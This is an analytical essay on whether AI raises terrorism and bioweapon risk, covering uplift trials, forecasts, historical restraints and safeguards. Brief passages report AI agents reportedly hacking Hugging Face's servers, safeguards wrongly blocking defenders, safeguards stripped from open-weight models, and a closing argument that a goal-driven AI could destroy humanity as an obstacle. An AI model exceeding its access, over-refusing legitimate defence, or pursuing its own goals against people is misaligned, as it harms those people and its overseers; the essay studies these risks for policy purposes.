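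Most specialists expect AI to change terrorism gradually. Byman and Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, predict that its effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told Modern Ghana that AI is more likely to be a "force multiplier" than to produce new kinds of attack.

AI has made a clearer difference in projects limited by a shortage of programmers. The Malian consultant built a national surveillance system with Claude doing most of the engineering, and Anthropic thinks lone hackers have run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Help with programming makes less difference to someone trying to kill a crowd with a car or a homemade bomb, because those attacks don't require a team of programmers.

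The lack of a clear case is less reassuring than it seems, because small improvements are hard to see in individual attacks. Suppose a group carries out 100 raids a year, and advice from AI raises its success rate from 40 to 45 per cent. Five more raids would succeed each year, but nobody could tell which five, so researchers would have to compare many attacks to detect the effect.

Boko Haram fights often enough for researchers to try to measure the effect of AI on its raids. They could compare its raids before and after the training that began in 2023, or compare them with raids by similar groups that had no such training. Even then, they would have to separate the effect of AI from that of armed drones, which the group was also learning to use.

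## How far AI lowers the skill needed

Uplift is how much a tool such as an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. To measure it, researchers give one group an AI model and a similar group only the internet, then compare how well they do. These experiments can detect effects too small to see in a single attack. If biological attacks have been rare mainly because they are difficult, a large uplift would remove much of that protection.

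Written tests are the cheapest way to look for uplift. In planning exercises, people write an attack plan and experts grade it. Laboratory trials, in which people do a harmless version of the physical work, are the most realistic but take months.

### Written tests and planning exercises

The troubleshooting test mentioned earlier, on which an OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of experts, is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that three dozen leading virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while the best model scored 43.8 per cent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, identifies that model as OpenAI's o3, from early 2025. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists,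 according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

These scores are high only by comparison, since a model that scores 43.8 per cent gets most questions wrong. The test also leaves out openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which assesses a newer model, cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

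*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examined whether untrained people could use the knowledge contained in AI models. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, while those with only the internet scored 5.1 per cent. The main result was that, across all the tests, AI multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent.

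Early planning exercises found little evidence that AI helped. In 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack on paper, but without a comparison group, there was no way to tell how much the chatbots had contributed. RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to work with or without a model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that the plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. Models have improved since then, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70.

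The US Government Accountability Office's test of chatbots showed that models do not always refuse such requests. According to CTC Sentinel, Tech Against Terrorism found that a third of the 27 models it tested gave real assistance with a mass-casualty weapon or attack. Both results are evidence that safeguards fail, but neither shows that a beginner could carry out the plans.

### The Active Site trial

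*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know each person's group.

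For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The trial's main measure of success was completing all three middle tasks, which represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

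Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group succeeded. The ratio in the table is the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's, so 1 means no difference.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Keeping cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Joining DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
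| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The last interval is so wide that it is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

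AI users did slightly better on other measures. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and mastered cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little and are unlikely to have helped them a lot.

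The trial was also easier than a real attempt because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to link the tasks into one continuous project.

### How both results can be true

A model can outscore virologists on a test and still be of little help to a beginner. Experts who knew which details mattered wrote the test questions, but a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it to the model. Novices using several models, including o3, scored 27.7 per cent on the virology test, while o3 alone scored 43.8 per cent. Much of the models' knowledge therefore didn't reach the novices' answers, even on a written test.

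Beginners also struggle to recognise bad advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show the cell-handling techniques that a chatbot can only describe.

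This seems to support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge, but some of the failures had nothing to do with manual skill. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' notebooks and chats. The DNA task began with choosing the right pieces and a way to join them, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate at the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 per cent.

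The 29 may have been more careful than the others, so better advice might not have helped everyone as much. But bad advice clearly explains part of the disappointing result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Some laboratory work may also need less skill than specialists thought. Biologists usually learn from a mentor how to keep cells alive, yet 55 per cent of the people with only the internet kept them alive. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Fewer than a fifth of either group completed the DNA task, which is evidence against their argument.

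Several hard steps in a row are a stronger barrier than any one of them, as in Aum's germ programme. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* gives the example of seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, which leaves a less than 1 per cent chance of completing all seven. That assumes one try at each step. With three independent tries, the chance at each step rises to 87.5 per cent and the chance of completing all seven to about 39 per cent. But a beginner may repeat the same mistake three times, and every attempt costs money and adds to the risk of discovery. An AI model that can work out why an experiment failed would make the extra tries more useful, and the virology test measures that ability.

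As of early December 2026, no completed trial of this kind with 2026 models is known. Models have continued to improve on computer-based tests. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), the leading AI agents matched or beat experts at tasks that combine biology and programming, and one model wrote a procedure and ran it on a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Such robots could replace some manual skill for people with access to them.

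### Poisons and viruses designed by AI

Other AI tools design molecules or genomes instead of giving advice. In 2022 an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, ran an experiment for a Swiss government institute that studies protection against chemical and biological weapons. The company took a model that normally looks for safe drugs and rewarded it for finding toxic compounds. Within hours it had produced thousands of candidates.

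The experiment caused alarm even though nobody had made any of the compounds. Audrey Kurth Cronin, quoted in CTC Sentinel, cautioned that they might be impossible to make, unstable or ineffective. Drug companies search through millions of compounds in the same way and find few worth producing. An attacker would also have to deliver the poison to its victims. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which German chemists had discovered in the 1930s, but had difficulty making and spreading it. New poisons would probably be more useful to a state that has skilled chemists and wants a weapon inspectors would not recognise.

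The AI-designed viruses announced in August 2026 went a step further, because scientists built them. A Stanford team used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that these viruses are more than 90 per cent similar to known ones and harm only the bacterium *E. coli*. The work had been public as a preprint since September 2025.

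The model's developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. The model did poorly on proteins from human viruses, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. But it is open-source, and other researchers have already retrained it for new tasks, so leaving out the data is a weaker safeguard than it would be if only the developers had the model. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that it is unclear whether a model would need data on flu viruses to recreate a dangerous flu virus, or could work it out from viruses in general.

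Someone with a harmful design would still have to turn it into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test whether it worked. Showing that a virus kills bacteria in a dish is also far easier than showing that one would spread among people.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the virology test. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI had those abilities but models had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA were subject to compulsory screening. Most of the experts had expected AI to take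 until after 2030 to match such a team on the test, but later testing found that o3 already had.

The institute also asked 77 people to predict the result of the Active Site trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. Knowing virology evidently did not help people predict how beginners would do, so there is reason to be cautious about experts' estimates of epidemics too.

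After learning the result, the 65 people who answered again lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Those figures include laboratory accidents. They also expected 7 per cent of AI users to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

Parry and colleagues then asked what people would think if a new trial found a fivefold uplift, from 5 per cent success to 25. The median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If all of the risk came from beginners, and their success rose fivefold, it should have reached 1.5 per cent. The smaller rise is what we would expect if beginners accounted for about a third of the risk:

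**0.3 × (2/3 + 5 × 1/3) = 0.7**

This is a rough calculation from rounded medians, but it suggests the forecasters attribute most of the danger to accidents, states and people who already have the skill.

Righetti's higher estimate of the risk from lone attackers, about 1 per cent a year, assumes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. In Active Site's trial, AI changed the success rate by −1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −9.9 to 6.9). A 10-point rise is outside that interval, even though the trial's tasks were easier than making influenza. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached the level that Righetti's higher estimate assumes, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work.

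### Novices and experts

AI could give many people basic competence, or it could make a few experts more dangerous. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people than about novices. In exercises run by Google and Anthropic, models sped up experts' research but often confused novices. The virologists who averaged 22 per cent in their own specialities could also learn a lot from a model that scored twice as high, and they are better placed than novices to spot its mistakes.

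Experts may also be able to do more harm when they succeed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before. Novices add to the risk mainly because there are so many of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 30,000 experts and 10 million science graduates, and that each year one in a million people in each group tries to start an epidemic. Over a thousand years, experts would make 30 attempts and graduates would make 10,000.

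| Situation | Experts' chance of success | Graduates' chance of success | Epidemics per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 0.01% | 4 |
| AI doubles experts' chance | 20% | 0.01% | 7 |
| AI gives graduates some competence | 10% | 1% | 103 |

Experts are the greater worry when graduates almost always fail, as in the first row, where experts cause three of the four epidemics. If graduates succeed even 1 per cent of the time, graduates cause nearly all of the epidemics.

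A laboratory trial could easily miss that change. If 77 people each had a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task, 46 per cent of such trials would have no successes. Researchers would have to recruit thousands of people or, as Active Site did, measure progress on easier tasks and partial steps. No comparable laboratory trial is known to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists.

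## Which restraints would hold for advanced AI

Someone who had learned from AI how to make a weapon would still have to want to use it, get the materials, avoid the police and prefer it to a gun or a car. Each of these obstacles has mattered much more for some technologies than for others.

| Technology | Who had access | Skill needed | Main use | Worst use | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
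| Dynamite and other commercial explosives | Almost anyone, for decades | Low | Mining and construction | Outside war, the bombing of Air India flight 182, 1985: 329 dead | Few people wanted to kill |
| Poison gas | States and chemical firms | Moderate to high | Industry, pest control and war | About a million people murdered with Zyklon B | Retaliation, norms and military habits |
| Nuclear fission | Nine states with weapons, about thirty with power stations | Very high | Electricity and deterrence | Hiroshima and Nagasaki: 110,000 to 210,000 dead | Scarce material, deterrence and the taboo |
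| State germ weapons | Up to 23 countries | High | Preparing for war | Japan's attacks in China: death toll disputed | Unreliable in battle |
| Chemical and germ weapons outside governments | A few sects, armed groups and individuals | High | Terror and insurgency | Tokyo subway, 1995: 14 dead | Difficulty, and easier weapons |
| Biology laboratories | Hundreds of thousands of scientists | High | Medicine and research | Anthrax letters, 2001: five dead | Few people wanted to kill |
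| Airliners | About 300,000 pilots | High, but hijackers learned in months | Transport | 11 September 2001: nearly 3,000 dead | Few people wanted to kill |
| Cars and lorries | Most adults | Very low | Transport | Nice, 2016: 86 dead | Few people wanted to kill |
| Malware | Thousands of people, then anyone with a copy | High to write, lower to use | Profit and espionage | NotPetya, 2017: up to $10 billion in damage | Profit, and uncertain physical effects |

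Technologies that were easy to get and use did limited damage each time. A driver or bomber acting alone can kill dozens of people, or at worst a few hundred, while killing hundreds of thousands has taken a state. Malware comes closest to being an exception, since anyone can copy it and it can spread around the world by itself, but it rarely kills. A contagious germ that an amateur could make would be both easy to get and enormously harmful, unlike any technology in the table.

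### Few people want to kill strangers

Cars are the clearest evidence that few people want to kill, because almost nothing else stops a driver from running into a crowd. AI does little directly to make that wish more common, but a notorious attack that used AI could inspire others, as the attacks that followed the 2016 truck attack in Nice suggest.

Chatbots might also encourage a person who is already drifting towards violence. On Christmas Day 2021 police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend" called Sarai. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, mention the case but doubt that it is the start of a trend. They argue that people become terrorists through a messy process that depends heavily on other people, and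 that nobody has yet shown how software could automate it.

### Motive and skill in the same person

Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner can attack a school but probably can't start an epidemic. Transformer similarly describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources.

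Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the virologist's ability. He imagines a model guiding an average person through weeks or months of work and helping to fix whatever goes wrong, much as technical support does. Experts who already want to kill could also do more damage.

The historical evidence for a negative correlation between the ability and the desire to kill many people is mixed. Of the twelve lone attackers in the Maryland data who each killed at least five people, only one was known to have an advanced education. But the masterminds of the big jihadist attacks all had degrees, and Aum recruited scientists. These groups lacked the right speciality for making biological weapons. A model with some knowledge of every field would be especially useful to educated, patient people like these who trained in the wrong subject. They may be a greater danger than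 Amodei's disturbed loner.

Amodei raises what he calls the best objection, that people who could use AI for a biological attack may not want to. Germs might infect the attacker, they don't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and they are hard to aim at anyone in particular. Months of laboratory work may also take more patience than most disturbed people have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and ideological terrorists have often been patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

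The objection deserves more weight than he gives it for impulsive killers, who carried out many of the recorded lone attacks. It hardly applies to a group like Aum, which kept working on biological and chemical weapons for five years.

### Accomplices and supporters

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of belief that could bring together a group of people who want to exterminate humanity.

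The first is cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make room for a better one. Aum held a version of it. Most believers wait for the end, but the dangerous ones think they must cause it. The second is extreme environmentalism, the belief that humanity, or at least civilisation, must disappear so that other species can flourish. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* published an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the belief that reducing suffering matters above everything else. Taken literally, it could justify killing everyone, since the dead don't suffer. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual who had openly adopted it. Guy Bartkus, who bombed the California fertility clinic in 2025, held similar beliefs.

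Such beliefs also limit which methods of attack people would use. RISE planned to repopulate the Earth, so it could not use a method that would leave the planet uninhabitable.

The need for a group keeps most of these wishes from being carried out. People often join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, romance or a desire for excitement, but Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that such ties would persuade many people to accept the end of the world. If AI replaced accomplices, this restraint would fail, because a person with an extreme belief would not need anyone else to agree.

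So far AI has replaced accomplices for only some tasks. It wrote most of the Malian surveillance system and the Yemeni group's missile software, which once would have taken a team of programmers. Someone still has to buy, move and use the equipment. Experts cited in tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje* say that AI won't replace the experience, organisation and logistics that complex attacks need. Kempkey and colleagues see a realistic possibility, with low confidence, that AI-enabled coordination will make attempts more frequent, more likely to succeed and more severe.

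Accomplices can also betray a plot, as RISE's recruits did. A company that runs an AI model can read what its users type and call the police, though OpenAI did not do so before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If an attacker runs an open-weight model at home, no company can read what they type.

Amodei points out that autocrats also need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Fully autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would have no such limits. Human reluctance has often failed to prevent atrocities. The SS, for example, found enough people to run Auschwitz. But if Orlov's account of submarine B-59 is right, one officer's objection helped prevent a nuclear attack in 1962. Amodei thinks we should worry more about powerful actors using AI to gain control than about small groups using it to destroy. This fits the historical record,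 in which states did most of the killing.

The need for supporters will still restrain political movements like the Fenians, whatever tools they use. It never restrained Aum Shinrikyo, and it doesn't restrain someone acting alone.

### Cheaper and more reliable weapons

Glazzard and colleagues, like Cronin, argue that terrorists look for new uses for familiar objects. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA found that the Memopark, a cheap Swiss timer that reminded drivers when their parking would run out, was also a reliable bomb timer. Terrorists have quickly adopted new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but in their attacks they mostly use what is cheap, easy and at hand.

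Glazzard and colleagues apply this history to AI by asking what it can do for terrorists, how easily they can get it and what effect it has. Chatbots are easy to get and save time on propaganda and research into targets, but the researchers find little evidence that chatbots have given terrorists new methods of attack. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons would still take great skill.

According to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026), Byman and Subrahmanian found that guns, homemade bombs and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group that experiments with new weapons gives intelligence services more chances to discover or infiltrate it.

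AI could make familiar weapons more reliable without changing this preference. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a former Boko Haram commander said that "trial and error can kill you" and that "AI gives you accuracy." Other former members said AI had been important in learning to weaponize drones. Breaking Defense (2026) therefore argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about as important as CBRN attacks.

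The preference for simple weapons also depends on how much harm the attacker wants to do. An attacker who wants to kill twenty people can use a truck instead of a germ, but one who wants to kill everyone can't. This restraint should therefore continue to hold for most terrorists, but it should do little to stop the few who want to kill far more people than they could with a truck or bomb.

### Retaliation and norms

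Anyone who set out to make humanity extinct would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) points out that this rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. Even suicide bombers usually die to help a group they want to survive.

Fear of retaliation helped prevent gas warfare in Europe after 1939 and nuclear war between the great powers. It did not protect people who could not retaliate, such as the Ethiopians whom Italy gassed in 1935, and it does little to deter a lone attacker who expects to die. Governments can still threaten retaliation against attacks that use advanced AI, but they have to know who attacked. Criminals and state-backed hackers already use some of the same AI tools, which could make it harder to tell them apart. AI should therefore weaken deterrence more for cyberattacks than for missile strikes, because radar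 and satellites can usually identify where a missile was launched.

Norms against use mostly apply to weapons and their effects, so the norm against germ weapons would cover a germ designed with AI. Terrorists also have their own norms. Research that Glazzard and colleagues cite suggests that extremists consider whether a technology fits their movement's morals and culture, and jihadists may reject religious propaganda written by a machine. Boko Haram, however, evidently did not object to asking chatbots for tactical advice.

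Some threats to these restraints have little to do with AI. The Cipher Brief's *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) suggests that the next global shock may be the use of nuclear weapons, because some leaders have become more casual about them and the public fears them less.

### Materials and detection

For nuclear weapons, AI weakens control of materials least of all the restraints, because advice cannot produce plutonium. Governments have much less control over the materials for biological weapons. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a request containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no federal rule required American companies to screen such orders. Mandatory screening would add an obstacle that better advice does not remove, though a skilled person might evade it.

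Detection is harder to predict. The Cipher Brief argues that a chemical or biological attack takes such complicated preparation that the security services should notice it, and that AI will help them by flagging suspicious purchases and unusual travel. But Aum's preparations were also complicated, and its neighbours complained for years before the police acted. Flagging more people also produces more false alarms, because real attackers are so rare.

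AI could help an attacker stay hidden by reducing the need to recruit helpers or consult human experts. But using a model hosted by a company also leaves a new trail. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether attackers choose hosted or open-weight models.

### The arithmetic of many users

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a general reason why past restraint might not last. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if progress continues, some discovery will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed.

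In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom suggests that continued invention may produce a technology that would very probably devastate civilisation under present conditions, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". States can't reliably prevent rare crimes or cooperate on global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. If he is right, we can learn very little about future technologies from the record of those already invented. But his argument doesn't establish that such a dangerous technology exists, or that AI-assisted biology is one. His remedies include much more intensive surveillance, which a tyrant could also use.

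Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose that 500 people in a world of ten billion each have a button that would destroy everything, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in a decade. The chance that somebody presses it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Torres was writing about accidents, which good character does not prevent, but the same formula works for deliberate attacks. If each of *N* people has a yearly chance *p* of acting, the chance that at least one of them does is:

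**1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. One in a million is close to the yearly rate of mass killing found among airline pilots and microbiologists, though those attacks killed far fewer people than an epidemic could.

Torres's buttons always work. Real attacks often fail, so *p* has to be multiplied by the chance *s* that an attempt succeeds.

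| Yearly chance that a person tries | People able to try | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 100% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 100% | 1% |

Whether destructive use stays rare depends almost entirely on the expected number of successful attacks a year. This is *N* × *p* × *s*, where *N* is the number of people with the means, *p* is the average chance that one of them attempts an attack in a given year, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI could raise both *N* and *s*, so Amodei's argument is worrying even if nobody's motives change. Giving more people the means could also raise *p*, because the newcomers would not have had the years of supervised training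 that biologists get.

The formula also assumes that people act independently, but attackers copy one another, so their attempts come in waves. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody tries, and that in the tenth year each of the million people has a ten-in-a-million chance of trying. The average is still one attempt a year, but the chance of at least one attempt in a given year falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. This lower chance is not reassuring, because there would be around ten attempts in a bad year.

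People also respond to attacks, so an early success can make later attacks less likely to succeed. On 11 September 2001, the passengers on the fourth plane fought back once they knew what had happened to the other planes. Such a response is possible only if the first attack leaves a society able to respond.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. After a better method is invented, people still have to build products with it and reorganise their work around them. American factories needed nearly 40 years after the first central power station to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the whole factory.

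They would also object to putting numbers into Torres's formula. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from many similar accidents, but they argue that AI catastrophes have no comparable past events. Forecasters' estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. The objection is fair for *p* and *s*, which nobody has measured for an AI-assisted epidemic, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high or low.

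Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI model, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model often can't see. A persuasive email, for example, might be an advertisement or part of a fraud. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the email. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on screening orders for materials.

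AI also helps defenders. Google has used language models to find flaws in open-source software so programmers can fix them before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think restricting AI could leave defenders worse off while determined attackers train their own models.

Events in 2026 provide evidence both for and against this view. In October security researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that emergency responders were strained but takes their effort as a sign that the system was working. However, attackers adopted AI tools within months. A criminal can download a program and try it on thousands of targets without having to reorganise a business, as a factory owner must to profit from a new technology.

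Defence is also easier in computing than in biology. A company can send a software fix around the world in hours, though many customers install it late. A biological virus spreads by itself while governments are still organising tests and vaccines. Amodei thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with AI-led cyberattacks, but he expects less from biological defences. Better air filtering, early detection and faster vaccines would reduce deaths from an epidemic whatever its cause, so they are worth having even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about AI.

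Glazzard and colleagues add that exaggerating a threat diverts money and attention from ordinary counterterrorism, and that public fear can push leaders into bad decisions, as it did before the invasion of Iraq. They also point to President Obama's warning in 2009 that terrorists might use a few keystrokes as "a weapon of mass disruption". No destructive cyberattack has since been confidently traced to a terrorist organisation. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* observes that the warnings about AI come from the industry's own leaders instead of politicians, which makes the parallel with Iraq imperfect. Those leaders know the technology well, but they also gain when people believe it is powerful.

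There is a strong case that the historical pattern will continue for ordinary terrorism. Most attackers will probably keep using guns, bombs and vehicles, with AI making some attackers more effective. The case is weaker for rare attacks with unlimited harm, because even if 99 per cent of terrorists prefer conventional weapons, the other 1 per cent could still attempt such an attack.

### Refusals, monitoring and open-weight models

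A company that runs its own AI model can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Most older technologies had no close equivalent to this restraint. Nobel's companies, for example, could not watch what a customer did with a stick of dynamite.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, describes several layers of protection in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, check its inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about the same hazard. He considers the best combinations very secure, though not perfect. They also limit legitimate research, since a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with harmful virology.

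Many companies' models do not reliably refuse dangerous requests. Tech Against Terrorism found that leading models fully refused only 57 per cent of potentially dangerous requests, according to tportal. Filters that detect weapons-related answers account for close to 5 per cent of what Anthropic spends on running some of its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that competitors will drop such filters to save money, and in January 2026 no law required companies to keep them.

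Refusals can also obstruct defenders. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 urging governments not to prohibit open-weight models, partly on the grounds that defenders need them.

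This new restraint largely fails for open-weight models. Casper says that anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards users have removed. Retraining a model to strip its safeguards or sharpen a harmful skill costs a few thousand dollars at most. He estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. If that gap persists, safeguards on a closed model mainly give defenders time to prepare. Six months may be enough to fix many software flaws, but very little time to pass a law on DNA screening or build up vaccine production.

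Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, on 15 October 2026. The study examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He also thought that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026.

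The forecast about Christmas is easy to check. The one about the kind of model is harder to refute, because almost any safeguards will look poor after a successful attack. Rating each company's safeguards in advance would make for a better test. The financial threshold also means the first major event might kill nobody, since NotPetya did several times $1 billion in damage without any known deaths. A car bomb planned with a chatbot would be outside the study's scope, although such attacks are closer to what terrorists already do.

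Other forecasters also expect serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, those figures imply a risk of about 4 or 5 per cent a year. Such an event could still be far smaller than the catastrophes that worry Amodei and Bostrom.

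### AI systems with goals of their own

All of these restraints concern people. Drivers and biologists rarely kill strangers, and the reasons are how they feel about other people, what they fear and what they have to lose. An AI system that acted on its own goals might have none of these reasons to hold back. Torres argues in *Agential Risks* that such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it could destroy humanity as an obstacle to some other goal, which in humans would be called instrumental violence.

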